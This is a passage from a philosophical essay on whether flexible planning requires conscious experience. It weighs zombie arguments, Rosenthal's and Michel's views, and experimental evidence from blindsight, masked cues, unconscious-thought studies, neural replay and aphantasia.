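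Much of this dispute makes little difference to whether planning requires experience. If zombies are possible, then planning doesn't require experience in principle, because a zombie plans as well as the driver does. If they are impossible, it follows only that a complete physical duplicate of the driver would be conscious, and a planner doesn't have to be a duplicate of anyone. A physicalist can consistently say that zombies are impossible and that a machine built quite differently from a brain could plan a detour without experiencing anything.

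The zombie argument also doesn't show that zombies are possible under the actual laws of nature. Even people who think experience is something beyond the physical world can accept that these laws rule zombies out. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues that experience depends by natural law on a system's functional organisation, so a sufficiently detailed functional copy of a conscious person would also be conscious. A defender of the three-step argument could likewise claim only that, given the laws of nature, every flexible planner has experiences. That would be enough for most purposes, since real animals and machines all obey those laws. However, Chalmers's principle applies to functional copies of conscious systems, and it doesn't imply that everything able to plan is conscious.

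The argument also doesn't show that people could plan without experience. Some people who think zombies are possible also think that experience is non-physical and affects what happens in the brain. If they are right, losing her experience could make the driver's brain fail, even though a zombie's brain in another possible world might work without experience.

Planning without experience is logically impossible only if the idea contains a contradiction. It isn't obvious where the contradiction would be in a system that works out where two roads lead and takes the better one. Even if there is none, the claim that humans can plan without experience needs evidence about humans, which thought experiments about zombies can't provide.

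### What consciousness adds to a thought

In *Consciousness and its function*, the philosopher David Rosenthal (2008) argues that human thoughts and desires gain very little by being conscious. His argument doesn't depend on zombies.

1. What a mental state does is different from what its being conscious adds.
2. Thoughts and desires are rational when their contents are related in the right way to each other, to behaviour and to the surroundings as the thinker perceives them.
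3. Thoughts and desires have their contents whether or not they are conscious.
4. They affect each other and behaviour in ways that reflect those contents.
5. Therefore, rational planning owes little or nothing to the fact that the planner's thoughts are conscious.

The driver's conscious belief that the car park is full makes her turn round, but it doesn't follow that she turns round because the belief is conscious. Similarly, a letter in blue ink may change a reader's mind, but probably not because the ink is blue.

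The third step relies on the fact that people have unconscious thoughts and desires. A thought has to be about something, so an unconscious thought must have content too. The fourth step explains how such thoughts could be useful. On many theories, a state counts as the thought that it is raining partly because rain tends to cause it and because it interacts with the desire to stay dry. If so, a thought with this content will tend to have sensible effects whether or not the thinker is conscious of it.

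Some philosophers have argued that a planner needs to be aware of its own thoughts in order to correct them. David Armstrong held that we can know what to think next only if we are aware of our current mental state. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argued that finding a mistake in a long chain of reasoning requires thoughts about each step. Rosenthal replies that a mistaken step will usually conflict with something else the person believes, and that this conflict is enough to locate it. The driver's plan to park behind the shop conflicts with her belief about Saturdays, so she has to give up one of them. She can drop the plan without having a further thought about it, because the belief is more strongly connected to the rest of what she thinks.

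Conscious thinking does seem to help with arithmetic and other tasks that involve explicit rules. Rosenthal thinks this is because people learn such rules by putting them into words and so apply them best in words, and expressing a thought in words also makes it conscious. On this view, the use of words explains both why the thinking is efficient and why it is conscious. He allows that the consciousness of thoughts may have some effects, but thinks they are too small or too varied to give it a significant function.

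The argument is weakest where it moves from the contents of thoughts to their effects. A woman may believe that the library closes on Wednesdays and that today is Wednesday, and still walk to the library. Her beliefs imply that it is closed, but she didn't put them together in time. Rosenthal says only that causal connections between thoughts must reflect rational ones to some extent. Consciousness could help by bringing together beliefs that would otherwise have stayed apart. He could answer that some other process brings them together and makes them conscious as a side effect. This is an empirical question, so he also cites experiments in which people apparently made better complex choices without conscious deliberation.

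Rosenthal also sets aside the consciousness of perception, which he thinks needs separate treatment. His argument applies directly if the driver thinks that the car park will be full. But if she pictures it, her image may have more in common with perception, so the argument is less useful for deciding whether she has to experience it. The argument is therefore a weak objection to Kanai and colleagues' theory, which is about sensory representations.

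Even if consciousness adds nothing useful to planning, planning might still never happen without it. The noise of a petrol engine doesn't help to move the car, but an ordinary engine can't run silently. To reject premise 3, Rosenthal needs to show that the thoughts people use in planning can be unconscious, not just that it serves no purpose for them to be conscious.

His theory of consciousness gives him a way to do this. He thinks a state is conscious when the person has a further thought that she is in it, and that thought doesn't seem to her to be inferred. He suggests that our ancestors first used the idea of inner thoughts and desires to explain what people said and did. They applied the same explanations to themselves, and with practice the inferences became so automatic that people stopped noticing them. Their thoughts and desires then seemed directly present to them, and so became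 conscious.

This account requires language. Rosenthal accepts that other animals have thoughts and desires, and that their perceptions are often conscious, but he sees little reason to believe that their thoughts are. If he is right, a jay could consciously see a nut and hide it for the morning without consciously thinking of the morning. Defenders of premise 3 would then have to identify something that only a conscious thought about the future can do. But the account depends on a disputed theory of consciousness, and without that theory Rosenthal still has to show that unconscious thoughts can produce plans as new and complicated as the driver's.

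### Why planning seems to need consciousness

Matthias Michel, Fleming's co-author, uses Rosenthal's distinction to explain why people find the connection between planning and consciousness so natural. Grilo (2026) summarizes Michel's paper *Consciousness doesn't do that* under the same title, and Michel has approved the summary. Planning is one of many abilities that researchers treat as signs of consciousness in animals. Michel thinks that they treat some of these abilities as signs because of armchair reasoning, which tends to involve two mistakes.

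In the first, which he calls the Consciousness-Only fallacy, people notice that a conscious state accompanies an ability and conclude that the ability requires consciousness. For example, when a car comes towards a pedestrian, she freezes, sweats and feels afraid. The fear seems to her to cause the freezing and sweating, but the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposes that an unconscious system that detects threats produces them. Similarly, the driver might feel herself weighing up the roads while an unconscious process chooses between them.

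The second mistake, the Consciousness-First fallacy, is to see that a conscious state contributes to an ability and wrongly assume that it does so because it is conscious. Michel's example is remembering the angle of a line for a few seconds. Many people feel that they do this by holding a picture of the line in mind. Yet their accuracy doesn't depend on how vivid the picture is, and people with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, do equally well. Researchers can work out the angle from activity in the visual cortex of people with aphantasia, and do so more accurately when the person remembers it better. Everyone may therefore remember the angle by using an unconscious representation, including people who experience a picture.

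The example is good evidence that people don't need a mental picture, but they may still need some other conscious state. A person can consciously know that a line leaned to the left without picturing it, just as the driver can consciously think that the car park is full without picturing it. To show that consciousness is unnecessary, an experiment would have to remove this conscious knowledge too.

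Introspection makes both mistakes hard to correct. Someone who decides against a hamburger in a restaurant is conscious of resisting it. If an unconscious process had stopped the thought of the hamburger from arising, she would have noticed nothing. She therefore counts only the conscious cases of self-control. The same bias would affect planning, because the driver can remember the routes she consciously rejected but not any that her brain discarded before she became aware of them.

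Michel argues that we lack good reason to think these abilities require consciousness, but he doesn't claim that the two are unrelated. He also objects that many of the experiments make signals unconscious by making them too weak to use. He thinks that until researchers run better experiments, finding such an ability in an animal should not persuade a sceptic that the animal is conscious.

This puts the burden of proof on anyone who argues that planning requires experience because people experience planning. Planning may still be some evidence of consciousness. As a comment on Grilo's summary points out, an ability that sometimes occurs unconsciously can make it more likely that an animal is conscious, if conscious animals are more likely to have it. But someone would have to estimate how much more likely, and knowing how planning works in humans may not be enough to do that.

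### Can an unconscious state be about the future?

Defenders of premise 3 would gain most by attacking Rosenthal's third step. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, experience is the source of intentionality, the property of being about something. If so, an unconscious state in the driver's brain can't by itself be about the car park.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs Searle's early argument for phenomenal intentionality theory. A mental state always represents a thing in a particular way. For instance, someone can think of a man as Superman without thinking of him as Clark Kent. Searle argues that only consciousness could determine which way the man is represented, because nothing about the unconscious brain or its causes and effects could. An unconscious state therefore represents something in a particular way only if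 it involves a disposition to produce conscious states. Searle calls this the connection principle, and Kriegel quotes his claim that "every unconscious intentional state is at least potentially conscious".

The way a planner represents things matters. Suppose the driver knows one street both as Mill Lane and as the road past the school, but doesn't realise that they are the same. If she sees a sign that Mill Lane is closed, she may plan to take the road past the school. But a navigation unit with two records for the street would make the same mistake, because it would mark only one as closed. The separate records explain the mistake without any appeal to experience. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick made a related objection, that Searle's idea of a way of representing something already includes consciousness. If the idea is understood more neutrally, something other than consciousness might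 explain it equally well.

Another argument for the theory is that only experience can make the content of a thought precise enough. Nothing physical about a person's brain or surroundings seems to determine whether she is thinking about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. But a planner could act without this precision, since a driver would brake at the same moments whether she wanted to avoid rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

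Even if experience is the source of intentionality, premise 3 doesn't automatically follow, because supporters disagree about unconscious states.

| Version of the theory | Source of an unconscious state's content | Could the driver compare routes unconsciously? |
|---|---|---|
| Every intentional state is an experience | It has none | No |
| Searle's connection principle | A disposition to produce conscious states | Yes, if she could become conscious of the routes |
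| Unconscious states borrow content from experiences | Their functional relations to her experiences | Yes, if they are suitably connected |
| Content depends on ideal interpretation | The experiences of a possible ideal interpreter | Yes |

Only the first version directly supports premise 3, and relatively few philosophers hold it. It has trouble explaining beliefs that people keep when they aren't thinking about them, such as the belief that grass is green. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the whole approach a "nonstarter" as a general account, because so much intentionality is unconscious. This objection is a serious problem for the first version, but it isn't enough to reject the others, which explain where unconscious states get their content. Some supporters of the first version reply that apparently unconscious states may involve experiences we are unaware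 of. This would save premise 3, but we could then learn little about whether planning requires experience by asking planners what they had experienced.

Searle's version supports the weaker conclusion that only a creature capable of consciousness can plan, even if it never becomes conscious of a particular plan. The last version doesn't require the planner to be capable of consciousness, since the relevant experiences belong to an interpreter who needn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the theory's main claims are about actual mental states and allow for possible ones whose content has nothing to do with experience. Those claims therefore can't show that planning requires experience in principle.

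Accepting the theory to defend premise 3 also makes premise 1 harder to prove. Premise 1 seemed reasonable partly because it required only an internal state that is about a possible state and helps to guide action. If no state is really about anything without experience, a critic can say that planners don't need real intentionality. They may need only states that carry the right information and have the right effects. The defender then has to show that such states aren't enough to find a way round a closed road.

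### Kirk's cat

The philosopher Robert Kirk gave zombies their name in 1974 and at first thought they refuted physicalism. He later decided that the idea of zombies was incoherent. Hauser (2006), in *Zombies and Consciousness*, reviews the book in which Kirk explains why.

Kirk thinks that anyone who finds zombies conceivable must also find it conceivable that experience is caused by the brain but has no effects on it. He asks us to imagine a zombie whose visual processes start to produce changing coloured patterns on the soles of his feet. The patterns correspond exactly to what is happening in his brain, but they don't affect it. He would never notice them, and his thoughts wouldn't be about them. If experiences also had no effects on the brain, Kirk argues, we couldn't notice, compare or remember them either, but we plainly do.

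Hauser finds this argument convincing. Sepetyi (2021) objects that Kirk assumes thinking is physical, which a believer in zombies can deny, and that he confuses elements of different scenarios. Even if Kirk is right, he has shown only that experience isn't an idle addition to a brain like ours. He needs a further argument to show which systems have experience.

Kirk's answer starts with a "basic package" of abilities, and he calls a system that has them a decider. A decider can acquire and retain information about its surroundings, interpret that information and assess its own situation. It has goals, chooses between courses of action and uses its information to control what it does. A decider sounds very much like a flexible planner, though it might choose without looking far ahead.

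Kirk considers the basic package necessary for phenomenal consciousness but apparently not sufficient, since a decider might act on unconscious perceptual information, as people with blindsight do. In his view, conscious perception also requires what he calls direct activity, which means that incoming information must give the system new abilities more or less instantly, such as the ability to respond without a prompt. The information must also affect the processes that interpret, assess and decide, whether or not it is relevant to the system's current goals.

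Kirk illustrates this with his cat, who sees a mouse nearby and hears a dog approaching from further away. The sight and the sound strike her differently, and this lets her change her goal from catching the mouse to avoiding the dog. In Kirk's view, the only intelligible explanation for how they influence her decision is that she is conscious, and that there is something it is like for her to see the mouse and something else it is like to hear the dog.

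Hauser still doesn't see why this way of working, or any other, must produce experience. His doubt seems reasonable. One can imagine a robot whose microphone interrupts whatever it is doing, so that it reconsiders its goals when it detects a dog. Kirk needs either to say what the cat has that this robot lacks or to explain why the robot couldn't do all this without experience. Pointing out that cats are conscious doesn't help, because everyone in this dispute can accept that.

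Kirk's theory would give premise 3 only limited support in any case. Direct activity concerns information coming in through the senses, so the cat would experience the mouse and the dog, but not necessarily the escape routes she considered. A planner might also lack direct activity. For example, a navigation unit could find a way round a closed road even if traffic reports had no effect on it until it looked them up for a calculation. Kirk's theory therefore fits better with the view that animals that plan have some conscious experience than with the view that they must experience their plans.

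### Which role is consciousness?

Kirk is a functionalist, so he thinks a state is conscious because of what it does. Functionalists have a good general reply to people who ask why some useful process should come with experience. If experience just is a certain role, nothing could fill that role without having experience, just as a glass can't contain H₂O without containing water. Critics can't refute this by repeating that the role seems possible without experience, but functionalists can't simply assume their theory either.

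Functionalism also makes it harder to ask, as Rosenthal and Michel want to, what a state does because it is conscious. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) uses height to illustrate a similar difficulty. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day, so their height can change while their bone length stays the same. But it would be absurd to study the advantages of height in basketball by comparing the same players in the morning and at night. Tall people are tall mostly because they have longer bones, so the comparison would leave out most of the effect of height.

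Schwitzgebel objects to the demand by Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau that experimenters compare conscious and unconscious stimuli that people can tell apart equally well. If consciousness consists partly in making information available for telling stimuli apart, matching them in this way may remove part of what the experimenters want to study. The same could be true of planning. If being conscious of the full car park consists partly in being able to plan with that information, we can't remove this ability and then ask what consciousness contributes to planning.

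In his reply to Schwitzgebel, Michel says that his main criticism does not require equal performance, only that experimenters make sure people in the unconscious condition still have some usable vision. Lau objects that Block defined phenomenal consciousness as separate from access, so researchers who treat it as a kind of access have changed the subject. Schwitzgebel answers that the two could be different concepts yet always occur together by natural law. Lau finds this hard to reconcile with blindsight, in which patients can answer correctly 80 to 90% of the time while denying that they see anything.

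Even if functionalists are right, they still have to show that every flexible planner must fill the role they identify with consciousness, and they disagree about what that role is. Workspace theorists identify it with the broad availability of information, and Kirk with the direct activity of incoming information in a decider. Neither is the same as planning. Animals could plan without filling the role if it includes being able to report a state in words. If it requires only that representations of possible outcomes guide a choice, premise 3 becomes true by definition, but a satellite navigation unit would then be conscious of the routes it compares.

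Broad availability is the most promising candidate because open-ended planning like the driver's seems to depend on it. If broad availability also makes her representations of possible states conscious, premise 3 is true in her case. But the argument wouldn't cover planners that can plan using a narrower system, as a rat in a maze perhaps can.

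## Experiments on planning without awareness

Rosenthal and Michel both leave it to experiments to settle how much people can do without consciousness. An experiment on planning could keep the cue, the goal or the simulated future out of the planner's awareness. For the driver, these are the barrier, getting to the shop and the full car park. Premise 3 concerns only the simulated future. Nearly all the experiments hide the cue, because an experimenter can flash a cue on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, but nobody knows how to give a person a thought about a car park and make only that thought unconscious.

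Success with a hidden cue therefore wouldn't show that people compared the outcomes unconsciously. Failure wouldn't show that the comparison has to be conscious either, because planning might only need a conscious starting point.

### Sight without awareness

People with blindsight can use visual cues they say they can't see. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments by Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues with a patient called DB. When they asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed in the blind part of his visual field, his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he pointed instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. According to *Concepts of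 visual consciousness and their measurement*, patients who can locate a flash accurately will still classify it as a blank if the experimenter offers that option.

In most of these tasks, the experimenter supplies the question and the possible answers, and the patient only has to guess. The patients resemble Penfield's epileptic patients, who carried on with a routine but apparently lost their flexibility. Blindsight is the more useful comparison because a seizure may disturb many functions at once, while a patient with blindsight is awake, reasons normally and sees normally in the rest of the visual field. Block's objection to Searle still applies, since patients with blindsight lack access consciousness of stimuli in the blind field as well as phenomenal consciousness of them.

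Experimenters can produce something similar in healthy people by masking a brief image with another one. *Disentangling conscious and unconscious processing* cites studies in which masked images influenced whether people held back a response, which of two tasks they prepared for, and how much they slowed down after a mistake. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, a review of research up to 2013, adds arithmetic and the analysis of meaning to the list, though other researchers have since disputed the arithmetic finding.

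The participants usually did the flexible part of these tasks consciously, although the abilities tested sound like parts of planning. In a typical study of inhibition, the experimenter tells people that a symbol means "don't press". Later, a masked version of it makes them slightly slower to press or more likely to hold back. The symbol triggers a rule they consciously prepared, so the study doesn't show that they could have worked out what to do without awareness.

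### Doing the opposite

A correct guess might come from flexible use of a cue or from an impulse that happens to be right. The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed a method that sets these two influences against each other. In one version, people see a word such as "referee" and then complete the stem "ref" with any word except the one they saw.

Suppose 20% of people would write "referee" without being shown it. People who consciously saw the word can follow the instruction not to write it, so the figure should drop towards zero. But if the word only became easier to think of, the figure should rise above 20%. People easily avoid the word when it is clearly visible, but they write it more often than chance would predict when the experimenter hides it.

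Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey used the same logic in a 2008 experiment, in which they asked the blindsight patient GY to name the position opposite a pattern's actual one. In his blind field, GY tended to name the actual position instead, especially at high contrast, and he scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

Exclusion tasks test part of what makes planning flexible, because people must override a ready response to follow an instruction they have just received. But the tasks don't require them to look ahead.

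In 2021 Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and his colleagues tried a related method on people and rhesus monkeys. A cue on one side of a screen indicated that a target would appear on the other side. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, both species moved their eyes to the target faster. When it lasted 33 milliseconds, they were slower, as though the cue had drawn their eyes to the wrong side. Because people report seeing the long cue but not the short one, the researchers concluded that monkeys also have conscious and unconscious vision.

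If that conclusion is right, a monkey can use a conscious cue to anticipate an event. But this needn't involve planning. After enough trials, a habit learner could store a high value for looking right whenever a cue appears on the left. The experiment could then show that monkeys need to see a cue consciously to form this habit.

### Learning from hidden cues

In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and his co-workers reported that people can learn the value of an action from cues they can't see. Their participants saw a masked symbol, then chose between gambling and playing safe. Gambling won money after some symbols and lost it after others. People gradually gambled more after the winning symbols, although they apparently couldn't tell the symbols apart.

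Lina Skora and her co-workers found no instrumental learning when they masked or suppressed the symbols, and concluded that such learning requires awareness. In a related experiment, participants first learned what the symbols meant while they could see them clearly, but failed to act on this knowledge when the symbols were later masked. This failure is more relevant to planning, because the participants already had the information they needed about the actions and outcomes and lacked only a conscious cue for which piece of it to use.

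Yet much simpler systems can learn from the results of their actions. A headless cockroach can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid a shock, and so can a rat's spinal cord when it is disconnected from the brain. Grilo also describes an experiment by Kato and co-workers in which monkeys with blindsight learned to use cues in their blind field to move their eyes to a hidden area of a screen. They went on searching after they had found the area, which suggests that they didn't know the cue had appeared.

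None of these animals had to plan, since a stored value for each action would have been enough. But the comparison makes Skora's results hard to interpret. If a headless cockroach can acquire a habit, it would be surprising if people needed consciousness to do so. Masked symbols may be difficult to learn from for some other reason.

### Weak signals

Michel (2025) thinks the reason is that masking leaves very little to learn from. On his view, most experiments that seem to link an ability with consciousness show only that the ability falters when the sensory signal is weak. He defines signal strength as how well a person can tell a feature apart from the alternatives, which is different from the physical intensity of the stimulus. For example, the same road sign gives a driver a stronger signal when she is wearing her glasses and a weaker one when something distracts her.

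Harder tasks generally need stronger signals. Michel compares this to competing against an Olympic weightlifter, who would have no advantage over him in lifting 20 grams but would easily beat him with a heavy weight. Similarly, a masked cue might be strong enough for a simple task but too weak for a demanding one. People would then seem to need consciousness for only the demanding task, even if consciousness contributed nothing to either. Planning is among the most demanding of these tasks, so experiments on it are especially likely to produce this misleading result.

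One of Michel's examples is blink conditioning with a gap between the tone and the puff of air, which Kanai and colleagues use as evidence that consciousness bridges the gap. As Grilo summarises the case, people who have been told about the connection still fail to learn it if they are distracted, and distraction during the gap also weakens this kind of learning in mice. But animals can learn across a gap in quiet sleep and even under anaesthesia, when they presumably aren't aware of any connection. Michel attributes the effect of distraction to a weaker signal from the tone, which matters only when there is a gap because learning is harder then.

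Michel explains the conflict over instrumental learning in the same way. Masking and similar methods leave people with almost no usable signal, whereas Kato's monkeys had lost awareness but retained a fairly strong signal. Ben-Haim's result has the same problem, because a cue that lasts 250 milliseconds provides far more information than one that lasts 33. When Ben-Haim told human participants how the cue and target were related, they could use even the short cue, but Michel suspects that the instruction made them more alert and so strengthened the signal. A better test would strengthen the short cue without making it conscious. If people or monkeys then became slower to find the target, poor information couldn't be the explanation.

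GY's exclusion results have this form, since he had more information when the contrast was high but did worse. Another way to deal with the problem is to make the conscious and unconscious signals equally useful and look for any remaining difference. Persaud and colleagues did this by matching GY's accuracy in his sighted and blind fields, then letting him bet on his answers. His bets matched his accuracy much less well in the blind field. Michel thinks that judging one's own accuracy and overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule may therefore have a real connection with consciousness.

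The best experimental evidence for a link between consciousness and flexible control comes largely from one man with unusual brain damage, and it concerns his awareness of a pattern on a screen. It supports the view that people need to be conscious of a cue to respond to it in a new way, but it bears very little on whether they must experience the outcomes they consider.

### Removing too much

Schwitzgebel objects that controlling for signal strength might remove part of consciousness itself. This objection doesn't depend on his comparison with height. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* also gives an example from psychology. Extraversion includes sociability, assertiveness and energy. A person can be energetic without being sociable, so energy and extraversion don't always occur together. But a researcher studying whether extraverts are more popular at work would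 be wrong to compare only people with equal energy, because energy may be one reason extraverts are popular.

According to global workspace theory, being conscious of a cue consists in its being broadly available. If this availability makes it possible to tell the cue apart from others, then equalising people's ability to do so removes part of the availability's effect. Schwitzgebel points out that experimenters therefore can't use the matching method to refute the theory, since they can trust the method only if they already assume that the theory is false.

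The same problem arises if consciousness improves discrimination but is distinct from it. Education increases people's income partly by getting them into better occupations, so a researcher who compares only people in the same occupation will underestimate its effect on income. Similarly, if being conscious of the barrier helps the driver to plan by making the barrier easier to distinguish from its surroundings, an experiment that matched conditions for discrimination would underestimate what consciousness contributes.

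Michel answers that researchers obviously have to control for signal strength in some cases. An experimenter who made people "unconscious" of a picture with glasses that blurred everything would conclude that every visual ability requires consciousness. An experiment could also fail to show unconscious Pavlovian learning, for which there is good evidence, just because the cue was very faint and the mask very strong. Michel thinks anyone who accepts that signal strength is a confound in these cases but not in others needs a principled way to tell the two kinds of case apart.

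He also argues that the separation between consciousness and signal strength is large, unlike the centimetre or two by which a person's height varies during the day. DB was sometimes more accurate when he reported no awareness than when he reported some. In healthy people, brain activity just before a stimulus appears can make them more confident and more likely to say they saw something, without helping them identify it. And GY still bet poorly when his accuracy was matched, so matching accuracy doesn't automatically remove every effect of consciousness.

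Schwitzgebel agrees with most of Michel's argument, but thinks consciousness and signal strength might still be related in a way that makes it misleading to match conscious and unconscious cues for strength. If people fail to plan with an unconscious cue that is too weak to be useful, the failure gives us no reason to think that planning requires consciousness. If they plan equally well with conscious and unconscious cues of equal strength, planning with those cues doesn't require consciousness, though consciousness might still have helped by making the signal stronger. Michel therefore seems right that testing whether planning requires consciousness takes a usable unconscious signal. Schwitzgebel's objection has more force against the conclusion that consciousness does nothing.

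### Cautious witnesses

All this assumes that people sometimes perceive things unconsciously. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that researchers should assume they don't until there is better evidence. People may have a faint conscious experience of a masked image but say "no" when asked if they saw anything, because they aren't sure enough to say "yes".

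Signal detection theory, which separates how much information people have from how willing they are to report it, shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an image raises the activity in a person's visual system by one unit on average, and the activity varies randomly with a standard deviation of one unit. If she says "yes" only when the activity is at least two units above its average without an image, she will report 16% of the images. But if the experimenter shows her two intervals and asks which contained the image, she can choose the one with more activity and be right 76% of the time. An experimenter who relied on her yes-or-no answers might conclude that she perceived most of the images unconsciously, although the same signal produced both results.

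Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau tried to avoid this problem. Their participants saw two intervals, only one of which contained a tilted pattern between the masks. For each interval they had to say whether the tilt was left or right, then bet on one of their two answers. If they perceived the pattern unconsciously, they should have been able to judge its tilt without knowing which answer to bet on. Peters and Lau found that as soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they could also bet better than chance. Phillips welcomes the result, but suspects that the bets measured whether people could detect which interval contained the pattern.

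The philosophers Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos think that an unconscious perception might give people a hunch that something was there, and that this hunch guided their bets. Phillips accepts that this explanation is coherent but thinks a single conscious signal is simpler. In their reply to him, *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, Berger and Mylopoulos continue to defend unconscious perception against the charge that the evidence for it is too weak.

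Blindsight is the hardest case for Phillips to explain as faint conscious vision. Lau argues that it isn't like ordinary vision near the threshold, because patients' yes-or-no answers and forced choices aren't related in the way signal detection theory predicts for a single signal. GY's exclusion errors are also hard to explain, because if he had faint conscious vision, a stronger pattern should have made it easier for him to follow the rule. Phillips may still be right about many experiments with healthy people. If so, their successes with masked cues don't show that they can do things unconsciously, and their failures show only that faint conscious vision is a poor basis for action.

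### Hidden goals and hidden deliberation

A driver might know where she is and where each road leads without knowing what she is trying to achieve. Some psychologists believed they had made people pursue goals unknowingly by priming those goals. In 2001 John Bargh and his co-workers gave people a word puzzle, and some of them got a version with words like "win" and "succeed". Everyone then had to make as many words as possible from a set of letters. When a voice over an intercom told them to stop, 57% of those who had read the achievement words kept going, compared with 22% of the others.

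The participants saw the words clearly and were supposedly unaware only of how the words affected them. They were also conscious of the task, so at most the priming made them more determined to do well at it. The evidence for even this effect is doubtful. In 2013 Christine Harris and her co-workers repeated two other experiments from the same paper, with 98 and 66 participants, and found no effect in either.

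Chess seems a more promising place to look for unconscious planning, because a player has to consider where moves would lead. In 2009 Andrea Kiesel and her co-workers asked people whether the king was in check in a simple chess position. They flashed and masked another position just before each one. Expert players, but not novices, answered faster if the masked position called for the same answer as the visible one.

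The experts had apparently distinguished check from safety without awareness, even in positions that never appeared visibly in the experiment. But in a second experiment, the effect disappeared with positions that were simpler but unusual. If the experts had been working out what each piece could attack, simpler positions should have been easier. Kiesel and her co-workers concluded that long practice had given the experts visual memories of common arrangements. Recognising a familiar arrangement is nearly the opposite of flexible planning, which has to work in unfamiliar situations.

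The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis claimed that people choose better between complicated options if they stop thinking about them. In his best-known experiment, published with co-workers in 2006, participants read descriptions of four imaginary cars. One had mostly good features, one had mostly bad ones, and the other two were average. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. When each car had 12 features, most of the distracted participants picked the best one, compared with about a quarter of those who had deliberated. Dijksterhuis inferred that the distracted participants had continued to weigh the cars unconsciously.

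Other psychologists had trouble reproducing the result. Mark Nieuwenstein and his co-workers ran a version with 399 people in 2015 and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the earlier studies and found that reports of an advantage came mainly from small studies.

Even a reliable advantage wouldn't have shown that people deliberate unconsciously. Participants may have formed an opinion of each car while reading about it and remembered that opinion after the anagrams. Those who spent four minutes deliberating could have talked themselves out of a good first impression. Newell and Shanks examined this and many other supposed cases in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) and found no convincing evidence that the processes were both unconscious and superior. *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?* (2014), a commentary on their work, adds that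 there is no convincing evidence of the superiority either. According to Dewey's *Review of Ben R. Newell & David R. Shanks, Open Minded*, Newell and Shanks argue in their 2023 book that much of the evidence for unconscious judgement fails to replicate, and that the little that does has better explanations.

This weakens Rosenthal's case that planners don't need conscious thoughts, because he cited experiments of this kind to support it. It doesn't affect the philosophical part of his argument, but without the experiments there is much less reason to believe that unconscious thoughts are enough for weighing several options.

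Shea and Frith (2016), in *Dual-process theories and consciousness*, distinguish whether a person is conscious of some information from whether she processes it deliberately. Part of the confusion comes from conflating the two. The participants who solved anagrams had consciously read about the cars, so if their brains did go on comparing the cars, an automatic process was working on consciously acquired information. By contrast, when a masked symbol makes someone hesitate, both the information and the process are unconscious. Most people who think that planning can be unconscious presumably have something like the first case in mind, since even on their view the driver sees the barrier. Experiments with masked cues are therefore a poor test of what they believe.

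### Unconscious simulation

Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn think that unconscious model-based planning probably doesn't exist. If it doesn't, they argue, Fleming and Michel face a dilemma, because conscious perception must either serve conscious planning or do something other than help with planning. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn choose the second option.

Their claim would help to defend premise 3, at least for humans. If all of our model-based planning is conscious, the driver's comparison of the two roads was conscious too. Surprisingly, the claim would also imply that a rat that stops pressing a lever because its pellets have become nasty is either planning consciously or not planning at all. But even if people never plan unconsciously, that wouldn't show why. Perhaps the brain can't run simulations without producing experience, or perhaps planning usually requires effort and attention, and these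 bring experience with them.

Fleming and Michel begin their case for unconscious simulation with the finding that activity in the visual cortex can represent an image that a person expects to see next. If people always experienced these predictions, Fleming and Michel argue, they couldn't notice when an expected image failed to appear, because they would seem to see it anyway. People do notice, so at least some representations of the near future are unconscious. This is a good argument that people don't experience everything their brains predict. But predicting the next picture in a familiar sequence is much simpler than planning, because it doesn't involve choosing an action.

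Fleming and Michel also cite a study of replay by Lennart Wittkuhn and his colleagues (2024), who scanned people's brains while they responded to images that followed a hidden pattern. During short pauses in the task, activity in the visual cortex replayed sequences of the images. Fleming and Michel take the study to show that replay helps people update what they know about a task and doesn't depend on conscious experience.

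Wittkuhn's result is more relevant to premise 3 than any result about masked cues, because the participants' own brains generated the sequences. But replaying earlier images may help people learn what tends to follow what, as in a successor representation, without helping them compare two courses of action. Being unaware of the pattern behind the images also does not mean having no experience while the brain replays them, since a person could briefly picture a few of the images without knowing that they followed a rule.

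Some of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Fleming and Michel use the word for rapid simulation. Critics who use it only for comparing outcomes and choosing between them, as the driver did at the barrier, can accept every finding about replay and still deny that anyone has demonstrated unconscious planning.

A more direct test would leave the cue and the goal in plain view. People could learn their way around a virtual building with a different prize in each room. The experimenter would then make one prize worthless, block the usual corridor and record people's brain activity while they chose a new route. Afterwards, they would say which rooms they had thought about. Suppose their brains had simulated the route to the worthless prize, the simulation made them less likely to take it, and they sincerely denied having considered it. That would be strong evidence that a planner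 can use a possible state without consciously representing it. A defender of premise 3 could still say that the thought was conscious for a fraction of a second and then forgotten. To address this, the experimenter would need to ask very soon after each simulation and check that people could report other equally brief thoughts.

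## Planning without mental images or episodic memory

Experimenters have trouble making a single thought unconscious, but some people report that their thinking lacks a whole kind of experience, such as mental imagery. If the driver had no mental imagery, she could still know that the car park fills up on Saturdays. Studying whether such people can plan is a fairly direct test of whether planning requires picturing the future.

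People with aphantasia have little or no visual imagery while awake, often from birth. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* estimates that they make up around 1% of the population. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire, which Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026) describe in *The diversity of consciousness*. Respondents imagine 16 details, such as the sun rising, and rate each image from 1 (no image) to 5 (as clear as normal vision). Total scores therefore range from 16, which means no imagery, to 80. The questionnaire measures only what people say they experience, so it can't show what their brains are doing.

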